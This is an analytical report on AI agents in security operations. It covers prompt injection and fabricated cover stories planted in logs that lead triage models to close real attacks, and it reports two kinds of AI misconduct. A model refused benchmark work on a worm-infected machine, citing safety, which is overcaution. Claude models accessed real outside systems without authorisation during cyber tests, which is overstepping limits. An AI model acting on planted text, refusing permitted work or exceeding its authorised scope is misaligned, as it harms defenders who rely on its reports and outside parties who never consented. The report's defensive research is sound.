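Summaries were easier to manipulate than classifications, probably because summarizing requires the model to select what to leave out as well as reach a conclusion. In the condition with a 96% success rate, the summaries omitted the attack or made it sound minor, but none explicitly labelled it benign. Searching the summaries for the word "benign" would therefore not have revealed the problem, and an analyst who read only the summary might not have known to look for an attack.

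These rates may not hold for newer models or real logs, because they come from tests of GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, on synthetic logs. Such figures go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, built from earlier published findings, predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but none succeeded against the real model. The weakness is likely to last longer than these rates, because models still process the evidence and the attacker's text together.

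Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the system track which field each piece of text came from, and that the model cite the fields behind any verdict of "harmless". They also say the model should not be able to recommend inaction unless ordinary software can check the supporting evidence. For serious alerts, they would treat the model's output only as advice.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, November 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B on poisoned evidence, using 64 cases for each task and model. Without a defence, the models assigned the wrong severity to between 27% and 56% of the alerts, but some of those alerts were hard even without planted text. A better estimate of the attack's effect is the share of alerts that a model got right on clean evidence and wrong on poisoned evidence, which was 19% to 25%. Even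 this may be slightly high, since a model can change its answer by chance.

In this study, summaries held up better than severity ratings, failing in 8% to 23% of cases. Pandey and Bhujang found the opposite, but the two studies define failure differently. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares counted any wrong severity level as a failure, even one that was too high, and judged summaries by whether they covered the required points. A SOC should therefore not assume either task is safe.

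The study also shows why filtering is difficult. A planted message might contain the address of the attacker's server. The SOC wants to keep the message away from the model that writes the summary, but it needs the address to block the server. *StateFence* therefore handles evidence differently for each task, which reduced the share of severity ratings spoiled by the attack to between 2% and 6%. Part of that improvement came from handwritten rules that set the severity for particular kinds of evidence, such as misuse of a privileged account, and those rules may not fit other incidents as well.

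Models also dismiss attacks when nobody has tried to influence their judgement. In October, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigated 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. It had to search the logs itself and then either dismiss each alert or pass it to an analyst. Across five ways of organising the investigation, it missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

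Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned nothing. One of the five approaches, which used each search result to choose its next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong account or the wrong hour. In the payroll case, an agent that searched for the attacker under the clerk's name would find nothing on the server, because by then the attacker was using the administrator's account. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, even though people may never look at a dismissed alert again.

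Tsegai and colleagues then redesigned the process. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. With the same model, the redesign reduced missed attack alerts to 3.1% but raised the share of alerts sent to analysts from between 8.5% and 14.0% to 18.4%.

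Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the test's 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed 5 attack alerts, or 2.2%, and raised no false alarms. The test is good evidence that the original agents investigated badly, but weaker evidence that the redesigned process would work where attacks and normal activity trigger the same rules.

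*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) evaluated Gemini 4, the most recent model in any of these tests, in a simulated company of 200 people with logs from 35 kinds of source. Conventional detection software raised the alerts, and a language model decided which ones to close. In one simulated two-day period, the software detected 39 attacks. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of them, removing those attacks from the analysts' queue. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and older model, did the same for 17. Both models also removed about 90% of the false positives, so a manager who saw only the shorter queue would think the system was working well.

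Fixed planted instructions had almost no effect in this simulation. They caused Flash-Lite to close one case and did not cause Gemini 4 to close any. Canale then used another model as an attacker. It wrote plausible explanations for its activity, such as approved maintenance, saw whether the alert was closed, and tried again. The results below exclude cases that the models closed without any planted text.

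| Model | Attacks closed after one attempt | Attacks closed after repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% of 27 | 56% within eight attempts |
| Gemini 4 | 17% of 24 | 17% within four attempts |

Real attackers seldom see a SOC's verdicts, so the figures for one attempt are probably more realistic. The samples are small (17% of 24 is only four attacks), but the result suggests that better resistance to planted commands does not solve the whole problem. Telling a model to treat log text as data does not help against a false explanation, because the explanation is itself data. A person or tool has to check it against a source that the attacker cannot write to, such as the company's maintenance schedule.

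### Incomplete work

An agent can recognise an attack and contain the right machine but still leave the intruder a way back in. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 23 models on this part of the job. The researchers attacked ten cloud computers over real network connections and saved a copy of each disk. The agents received the copy along with alerts and scan results from a security product. They had to write reports on what had happened and a plan for repairing the damage, but did not carry out the plan.

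Only 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions triggered an alert. The rest left only traces, such as a changed configuration file or a scheduled task that would restart the malicious software. The researchers divided the work into 280 checkpoints. On each one, an agent could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two for planning (proposing a correct step and making the repair complete). On the payroll workstation, an agent that proposed deleting the attacker's program but left the task that reinstalls it would get only one of the two planning points.

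No model achieved complete detection and repair on any of the ten computers. All 23 scored higher on detection than on planning.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine computers) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the best scores partly because they exclude a computer attacked with a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The model refused to work on that computer on every attempt, citing safety. If that computer counted as zero, the model's detection score would be about 71% and its planning score about 59%. A SOC that relied on this model would have received no report on that incident, and could not have foreseen this from a test that averaged only completed cases.

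Most of the planning points the agents lost were for incomplete repairs rather than wrong ones. The agents usually proposed a sensible first step, such as stopping a malicious process or deleting a file, but often failed to replace stolen passwords, block the attacker's outgoing connection or check that the company's normal services still worked. They also tended to follow the alerts instead of searching the whole disk. On average, they scored 75.4% for detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access after a restart or clean-up.

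These results are still a large improvement on the conventional disk scanner in the same study, which scored 2.1% on those mechanisms. The scanner matches files and settings against known patterns and cannot connect scattered clues. An agent that does 60% of the work may be very useful to an analyst who expects to finish it. But the agent is dangerous if its report leads the SOC to close the incident, since the attacker can return through whatever the agent missed.

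Newer releases were usually better, but not always. Planning scores for Claude Opus rose from 56.4% for version 4.5 to 65.7% for 4.7, while those for Kimi fell from 50.7% for K2.5 to 43.0% for K2.6. The three language models used as judges were also among the models tested, which could have biased the results, but Wang and colleagues found little sign that any judge favoured its own model family. A security expert also graded a sample covering 60 checkpoints, and the expert's scores were very close to the judges'.

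Part of the problem seems to be that agents lack a routine. Wang and colleagues gave some agents written procedures based on those of a working incident response team, without any answers to the test cases. GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer rose from 26% to 83%, and Opus 4.7's overall detection of survival mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one computer and 11 on another. The researchers think it probably stopped searching when it reached the end of the procedure's list, as a playbook would.

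*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes how language models can lose track of earlier findings as new ones accumulate during a long incident, and then propose inconsistent steps. In the payroll case, an agent might correctly identify the stolen administrator account early on and then omit it from the final repair plan.

### Which way an agent errs depends on its setup

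The same model can become more or less likely to escalate an alert depending on how it reviews its own verdicts. Tsegai and colleagues tested two review methods on GPT-4.1. In the first, the model criticised its initial answer and revised it, which turned 73 dismissals into escalations and raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65. In the second, it wrote and answered a set of checking questions, which turned 79 escalations into dismissals and cut the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. Both methods spoiled more verdicts than they corrected (79 against 16 for the first, and 132 against 25 for the second).

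The agent's job may also affect which kind of error it makes. The agents in *OpenSec* had containment tools, a deadline and an attack in every episode, and they mostly took too much action. Agents that sorted a queue of mainly harmless alerts mostly dismissed too many. The models were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. In Canale's simulation, however, one system made both errors. The model closed alerts for real attacks, and when software acted automatically on its verdicts, 2 of the 16 containment actions per day hit harmless activity.

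A test that counts only one kind of error is easy to pass. An agent that never contained anything would have a false positive rate of zero in *OpenSec*, and one that dismissed every alert would never waste an analyst's time. Before letting an agent act, a SOC needs to test it on both real attacks and harmless incidents, using the exact combination of model, instructions and tools it plans to deploy. It needs to count missed attacks, wrong actions and unfinished repairs from the same runs.

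## What does a wrong automatic action cost, and when is waiting worse?

Missed attacks and wrong actions rarely do the same amount of harm. Isolating a healthy laptop may keep an employee from working for a morning, while leaving a compromised one connected may let an attacker reach the payroll server. Whether software should act without waiting for a person depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how likely the alert is to be real. People tend to overestimate that likelihood because they forget how rare attacks are among the events a SOC examines.

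### Why most alarms are false

The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate, which in medical testing is how common a disease is before anyone takes the test. Axelsson illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick will test positive, but so will 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

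Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead, 58% are real, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a detector long before that point. He also saw no reason for the base rate to improve, since computers would keep producing more harmless data.

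The same arithmetic applies when an AI system decides which alerts to act on. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 come from real attacks, and the system acts on 95% of the real ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It makes 19 correct containments and about 100 wrong ones. It handles 99% of the alerts correctly, yet only about one in six of its actions is right. The table shows how that share changes as the system improves.

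| Real attacks acted on | Harmless alerts acted on | Right actions a day | Wrong actions a day | Share of actions that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 100% | 1% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19 | 50 | 28% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |

Test results are also hard to apply to a live SOC because base rates differ. In the replay by Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of 1,247 alerts (18%) came from an attack, compared with 0.2% in the example above. On their alerts, the system in the first row would take about 214 right actions and 10 wrong ones, so 95% of its actions would be right. A manager who saw only that result would greatly overestimate how often the system's actions would be right in production.

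*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) points out that responding to every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Any such policy has to weigh the harm from a wrong action against the harm from delay.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, W the cost of a wrong action, and D the damage an attacker does while the SOC waits for a person to decide. If the software acts at once, it loses W whenever the alert is false, so the expected loss is (1 − p)W. If it waits, the expected loss is pD. Acting is cheaper when pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

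p > W/(W + D)

| Asset | Cost of a wrong action (W) | Cost of delay (D) | Isolate automatically above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Payment server | $200,000 | $100,000 | 67% |

Suppose an alert has a 16% chance of being real, like the average action in the example above. For the laptop, the expected loss is $420 from acting and $8,000 from waiting. For the payment server, it is $168,000 from acting and $16,000 from waiting. Isolation is therefore justified for the laptop but not for the server, so one threshold can't be right for all assets. A 1% threshold would shut down payments on very weak evidence, and a 67% threshold would leave some laptops connected even though they were probably compromised.

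D is the cost of the delay, not the whole attack, so it depends on how soon someone can decide. If an analyst can check the laptop within minutes, D might fall to $5,000, which raises the threshold to 9%. If nobody is on duty overnight, D for the payment server might rise to $600,000, which lowers its threshold to 25%. W varies too. A payroll server costs much more to lose on payday than the day after, and an action the SOC can quickly undo costs less than one it can't.

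The formula also assumes that isolating a machine costs nothing extra if the attack is real, because the SOC would have had to take it offline anyway. If the outage costs W whether or not the attack is real, acting is worthwhile only when pD is greater than W. The laptop's threshold stays at about 1%, but isolating the payment server is never worthwhile, because the outage would cost twice as much as the delay even if the SOC were certain of an attack.

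An unpredictable agent makes W hard to estimate, because the SOC doesn't know which action the agent will take. Suppose an agent that handles laptop alerts isolates the laptop 95% of the time and the payment server the other 5%. The average cost of acting on a false alert rises from $500 to $10,475, and the threshold for acting rises from a 1% chance that the alert is real to 17%. A 16% chance would easily justify isolating the laptop, but not letting this agent act. The SOC might miss the problem in testing, since the agent has a 60% chance of isolating the laptop in all of ten trial runs.

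The agent's stated probability must also be accurate. An agent that states 70% confidence but is right only half the time would clear the payment server's threshold when it shouldn't. The arithmetic also assumes false alarms are accidental, but an attacker may cause one on purpose.

Some security companies already choose which actions to automate by how much disruption they could cause. Johansen's *IR in focus*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, recommends isolating individual machines automatically but leaves disabling accounts and cutting off parts of the network to people, because each organisation has to weigh the disruption. However, the guide's example uses the same trigger for workstations and servers, which would be reasonable only if losing any server disrupted the organisation about as little as losing a workstation.

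### The case for speed

The strongest reason to let software act is that attackers have become much faster, which raises D. A common measure is breakout time, the time an intruder needs to get from the first compromised machine to another. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the average breakout time measured by the security company CrowdStrike fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report to 48 minutes in its 2025 report and 29 minutes in its 2026 report. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. The average investigation in Prophet Security's survey took about 75 minutes, so a typical intruder would reach a second machine well before the analyst finished.

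Theft can begin even sooner. CrowdStrike (2026) describes an attacker who started copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike's August threat hunting report (2026) describes a group that was stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

AI agents are speeding up attacks further. Columbus quotes a CrowdStrike executive's estimate that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard issues dozens. In a campaign against healthcare organisations in Argentina, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt, and had extracted five password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) 17 minutes later. In July, an agent completed a whole attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Microsoft's annual security report also found that AI had let attackers find credentials, spread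 and steal data in minutes instead of days, according to Coker (2026) in *Microsoft*.

A slow response can be very harmful in these conditions. In September, AI agents carried out most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers. According to Columbus, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin its response and another nine to contain the intruders. At 1,500 commands an hour, an agent could issue about 42,000 commands in those 28 hours.

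Many in the industry conclude that defenders must act at machine speed. Google Cloud (2026) calls human-speed triage obsolete, and CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* predicts that attackers will outpace anyone who relies on it. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for letting AI find and fix threats on its own. The decision rule supports part of this argument. If faster attackers raise the payment server's D from $100,000 to $800,000, its threshold falls from 67% to 20%, and it makes sense to isolate the server automatically on much weaker evidence.

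### Speed helps only if the action is right

Most of these figures come from companies that sell automated defences, which have a reason to publicise their fastest cases. Other figures suggest that slow detection is often a bigger problem than slow response. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. The median time an intruder spent inside a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days in espionage cases. Software that isolates a machine one second after an alert can't act during that time, because there is no alert yet.

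Google Cloud's case rests on another Mandiant figure, the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second taking over, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure therefore measures how quickly access changes hands, and the second group still needs time to do damage. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent, since a more serious attack may follow. But a SOC has many routine alerts, so it should automate the response only where a wrong action would do little harm.

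Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes the argument more broadly in *Machine Speed is a lie*, written under the name MalwareTech (2026). Automated attacks are decades old. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison, and Hutchins argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks don't need AI.

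Hutchins is right that speed alone doesn't create a need for AI. Preventive measures, such as fixing the flaw a worm exploits, work however fast the worm spreads, and a playbook can isolate a laptop as quickly as an agent can. But a worm follows a fixed route, while the agent in Argentina tried another route when its first one failed. Hutchins also wrote in September that most attackers had not yet adopted generative AI. That may still be true, but it is becoming less reassuring, because by October CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the whole first half.

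A short delay can be worthwhile even against fast attackers. Suppose two more minutes of checking cut wrong actions from 1% of harmless alerts to 0.1%. The share of actions that were right would rise from 16% to 66%, and a typical intruder, with a breakout time of 29 minutes, would gain little from the delay. An intruder who broke out in 27 seconds would gain a lot, but the SOC can still isolate laptops immediately, because the threshold for isolating them is only 1%. It can reserve the extra checking for machines that are expensive to disconnect.

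Acting early can also be a sign of poor checking. In *OpenSec*, GPT-5.2 acted soonest and also had the most episodes with a wrong containment. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) similarly uses the breach of the phone software company 3CX to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence when closing alerts.

An organization can also shorten a 19-hour wait without full automation. The Dutch institute spent those hours working out a containment plan, and its volunteers had to gather in person to carry it out. A plan agreed in advance and someone on call with the authority to use it might have removed much of the delay. For a payment server, reducing D this way may be safer than giving an agent permission to disconnect the server.

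### Outages caused by security automation

Three large outages show how much damage a mistake in a security system can do. Faults in security automation, not decisions by AI agents, caused all three.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it new detection rules so that it can respond quickly to new threats. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, one type of rule could check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st, as did the first rules sent to customers. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a rule that checked the 21st for a specific value. The software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and crashed. Because it ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed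 too.

The CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike stresses that the rules in the update are separate from the AI models in its software. It had not been releasing these rules in stages, but it now sends each one to a small group of machines first and lets customers control when and where they receive updates.

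Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its bot defence uses a machine learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a program. The model depends on a file that lists the traits to consider, called features. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), Cloudflare refreshed this file every few minutes and sent it across its whole network because attackers change their tactics quickly. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it over a limit of 200 features and crashed the software that handles traffic. The main disruption lasted from 11:28 to 14:30 UTC.

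At first, only part of the database had received the change, so the system produced a mixture of good and bad files. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers initially suspected an attack. Some customers were on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Of the three failures, this one is closest to a wrong action by an AI system, because automatic rules acted on a model's bad scores, although the cause was an ordinary software fault.

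On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were gradually introducing the main change when they found that an internal testing tool didn't support it. They turned the tool off through a separate system that updates every server within seconds. Nobody had used the off switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered an old bug. For about 25 minutes, the resulting errors affected 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

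In each case, the company had built a way to change every machine quickly to keep up with threats, which left no time to notice a fault on a few machines before it reached the rest. The decision rule above counts the cost of one action at a time, so it underestimates the risk of repeating a mistake across many machines. If isolating one healthy laptop costs $500, isolating 10,000 costs at least $5 million, and probably more because the help desk cannot restore them all at once. A perfectly consistent agent would increase this risk, since every copy would make the same mistake on similar alerts.

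Releasing changes in stages limits the damage, but it leaves the last machines unprotected for longer. Cloudflare started adding such safeguards after the November outage but had not finished by the December outage. It then prioritized the work under a plan named "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare, 2025). One planned change is to let traffic through without a score, instead of blocking it, when a configuration file is faulty. This "fail-open" design keeps websites running but may let some attacks through, so Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose whether traffic is let through or blocked.

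### Agents that misjudge the scope of their task

An estimate of W normally covers the organisation's own systems, but an agent may also act on someone else's. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. None of the instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack.

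Anthropic found two recurring problems. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to risk harm to complete their task. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of that incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

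These were offensive exercises, run without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to attack anything. They are therefore only indirect evidence about defensive agents, but a defensive agent could make the same mistake about scope. In the payroll case, an agent told to stop the attacker might find that the stolen password also opens a supplier's system and start disabling accounts there. The company's estimate of W would not include the harm to the supplier.

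In a simulated version of one of these tests, newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the worst model in the incidents. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Even at the lower rate, a SOC should not rely on an agent to infer which systems it may touch.

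## Does predictable behaviour help the attacker?

An attacker who can foresee a defence can plan around it. If a rule raises an alert after ten failed logins in an hour, the attacker can stop at nine. The attacker can also trigger the defence deliberately. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out. A defence that nobody could foresee would be harder to exploit in either way, which is one argument against making automated responses predictable.

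Predictable behaviour can help an attacker, but the owner and the attacker need not be able to predict the same things. Experience with Microsoft Defender, a widely sold product, shows that an automated response can surprise its owner and still be open to manipulation.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender is a family of security products for computers, accounts, email and cloud services. Its automatic attack disruption feature contains attacks without waiting for the customer's approval. As Microsoft describes it, the software combines signals from these products into one incident, identifies the computers and accounts the attacker controls, and acts on them. It uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models. Unlike with a playbook, customers do not write the triggering conditions.

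The software can disable an account, or stop a suspicious account or device from communicating with protected machines. In May 2026, Microsoft added a preview of automatic device isolation, which cuts a compromised workstation off from almost everything except the security services analysts need to investigate it. The isolation covers only devices involved in the incident and ends after a set time unless operators end it sooner.

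In a post about the feature, Microsoft gives the example of QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detectors raised alerts in the same second, the software selected isolation 102 seconds later, and the workstation was offline 128 seconds after the first alerts. That is quick compared with the 29 minutes an average intruder takes to reach a second machine. However, the 128 seconds exclude the time between the user opening the malicious file and the first alerts, which could have been up to 53 minutes.

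Microsoft says it maintains at least 99% confidence for containment actions. By confidence it means precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks, so the figure reflects how rare attacks are. But Microsoft calculates it from past activity on customers' networks, so it is weak evidence of how precise detections would be when an attacker wants the software to act.

### Setting off a response on purpose

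*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper that the SANS Institute published in the same month, describes such an attacker. Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder using several of them. Defender disabled all 18, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). One belonged to the administrator of the domain, the system that manages the network's accounts and logins, and the domain became inaccessible.

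Software can have good evidence for each action without accounting for their combined effect. An attacker can exploit this by producing convincing signs of compromise, so that the defence itself causes the outage. Unlike planting instructions in logs, this does not depend on giving a model false information, because the suspicious activity really happens. High precision therefore does not prevent the attack, and the company could lose its domain even if every detection were correct.

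Defender disabled the accounts in the test, an action it was already taking in 2025. Disabling an account is separate from the new isolation feature, so the limits on isolation would not have prevented the result. CSO Online nevertheless presents the paper as a warning about that feature.

One laboratory test with 18 accounts can't show how easily this would work in a large company. An attacker who can misuse many accounts already has considerable access, and disabling most of those accounts might be the right response. Disabling the last administrator account is harder to justify, because someone has to restore the others. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO Online that attackers could use badly configured features to delay a response by disrupting administrators' accounts.

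A Microsoft spokesperson had no comment on the paper, but advised customers to leave attack disruption on because even a few extra minutes can help an attacker. The spokesperson said customers can exclude users, devices and network addresses, and can reverse any automatic action. But only someone who can still sign in can reverse an action. If an account exists both in a company's own directory and in Microsoft's cloud directory, Defender disables it in both. A company therefore needs at least one emergency administrator account that the software cannot disable.

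Exclusions carry a risk too, since an attacker who takes over an excluded account faces no automatic response. Microsoft's documentation advises against them for much the same reason. An alternative is to use a less disruptive action on important systems. DorFenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, explains that Defender classifies machines by role and adjusts its response to match. On a domain controller, a server that handles logins for the whole network, it can contain the user involved and leave the server running.

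### What the owner needs to foresee

Enriquez also describes an incident from spring 2025, in which an employee typed a password into a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender had done this. They thought an attacker was spreading through the network and escalated the incident to the company's security leadership. The response interrupted the attack, but its unpredictability wasted the defenders' time without hindering the attacker.

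Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* shows that Defender tags each affected incident and keeps a central list of its actions, where staff can undo them. These help people recognise an action afterwards, but to foresee one they have to understand the settings, which can be misleading. Microsoft's configuration guide notes that attack disruption can act without manual approval even on devices set to "Semi" automation. It also warns that a company's own script for keeping active employees' accounts enabled could restore an account that Defender had just disabled.

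The owner needs to know which actions the software may take, on which systems, how many it may take without permission, and what the worst result would be. An attacker may learn all of this too, since much of it is in public documentation and an attacker can buy the same product and practise on a private network.

Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent may know how their system works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. For a SOC, this means choosing limits that still work when the attacker knows them. If software may disable only three accounts before a person must approve more, an attacker who knows the rule can still use it to lock out only three people. The secret part should be small and easy to change, such as which server will receive an extra check tonight.

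A simulation by Canale gives some support for fixed limits. In the complete version of the system, ordinary software sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and a language model decides only some of the rest, so 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Over three simulated periods, the model closed none of the 25 attacks it had to decide, and an attacker who kept adjusting its cover story failed in all seven cases it tried. But the model closed four attacks in three further periods, and seven cases are too few to show that the method is safe.

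The same system detected only 17% of attacks of types it had not been tuned for. A fixed limit restricts what a triggered response can do, but it does not help the SOC find an attacker who stays below the alert threshold. Random checks can help find such an attacker.

### One guard for two servers

Suppose a company has two servers. Losing the first would cost 10 and losing the second would cost 5. The company can guard only one server at a time, for example with a thorough inspection that stops any attack there. If it always guards the first server, an attacker who knows this will attack the second, and the company will lose 5.

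Suppose the company guards the first server with probability p and the second the rest of the time. An attack on the first causes an average loss of 10(1 − p), and an attack on the second causes an average loss of 5p. The attacker knows p but not which server the company is guarding tonight, and chooses the server with the higher average loss.

| Chance of guarding the first server | Average loss if the attacker chooses the first | Average loss if the attacker chooses the second | What the company should expect to lose |
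| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 67% (two times in three) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.50 | 5 |

The best choice makes both servers equally attractive to the attacker, which happens when 10(1 − p) = 5p, or p = 2/3. The company can publish these odds without losing anything, because an attacker who knows them still cannot gain more than 3.33 on average. It can also record each draw, which the attacker does not know, and later check that the guard was on the first server on about 200 of 300 nights.

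In what game theorists call a Stackelberg security game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and picks the best reply, as *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) explains. The defender leads and usually commits to a mixed strategy, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible ways of placing its guards. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason for thinking that defenders can commit this way. Attackers can watch a defender over time, so the defender acquires a reputation for using particular probabilities.

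A company may not know whether an attacker has studied its odds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that in many security games, the best odds against an attacker who has studied them also suit one who chooses a target without knowing them. This is not always true when an attacker can strike several targets, as a network intruder often can.

Randomising can still help in that case. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes to two targets and a single perfect sensor. If the attacker can see where the sensor is, it takes the other route. The defender would then want to move the sensor, and the attacker would then want to switch routes, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. With the paper's payoffs, the defender scores −1 if the sensor is in a fixed, visible place. Placing it by a hidden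 coin flip raises the average score to 0, even though the attacker now tries both routes.

Organisations outside computer security have used these methods. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites systems for planning US Coast Guard patrols, fare inspections on public transport and wildlife protection.

An erratic AI agent is a poor substitute for a random draw with planned odds, because nobody has chosen the agent's odds. If its choice between the two servers happens to vary evenly, the company loses 5 on average, no less than if the agent always guarded the first. The attacker may also be able to shift the agent's odds through text in the logs, which would not affect a random number generator.

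### Where randomising fails

The calculation above assumes that the attacker cannot see the result of each draw. If the attacker can see where the guard is, the company loses 5 on the two nights in three when the guard is on the first server and 10 on the other nights. The average loss is 6.67, which is more than the company would lose by always guarding the first server. Software should therefore make the draw as late as possible, and ordinary staff accounts should not be able to read the result until the check is over.

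Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. An attacker who targets the first server has a one in three chance of success each night. If blocked attempts have no consequences, the chance of at least one success in five nights is 87%. The figure of 3.33 applies only if the SOC removes the attacker after the first blocked attempt, or otherwise makes it hard to try again.

An attacker who has seen only a few draws may misjudge the odds, and this can hurt the defender when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose the attacker values both servers equally and attacks whichever seems to be guarded less. In theory, the company should guard the first server just over half the time, so that the attacker chooses the second and the average loss is 2.50. But an attacker who has watched for 25 nights will wrongly conclude about half the time that the first server is guarded less, which raises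 the average loss to about 3.75. If the company guards the first server 60% of the time, the attacker makes this mistake about 15% of the time, and the average loss is about 3.15.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) found the same problem in simulated games with five targets. The theoretically best odds did badly on average when attackers had seen only a limited number of draws, because those odds tend to lie at the point where the attacker's choice changes. Odds set a little further from that point worked much better and were just as easy to compute.

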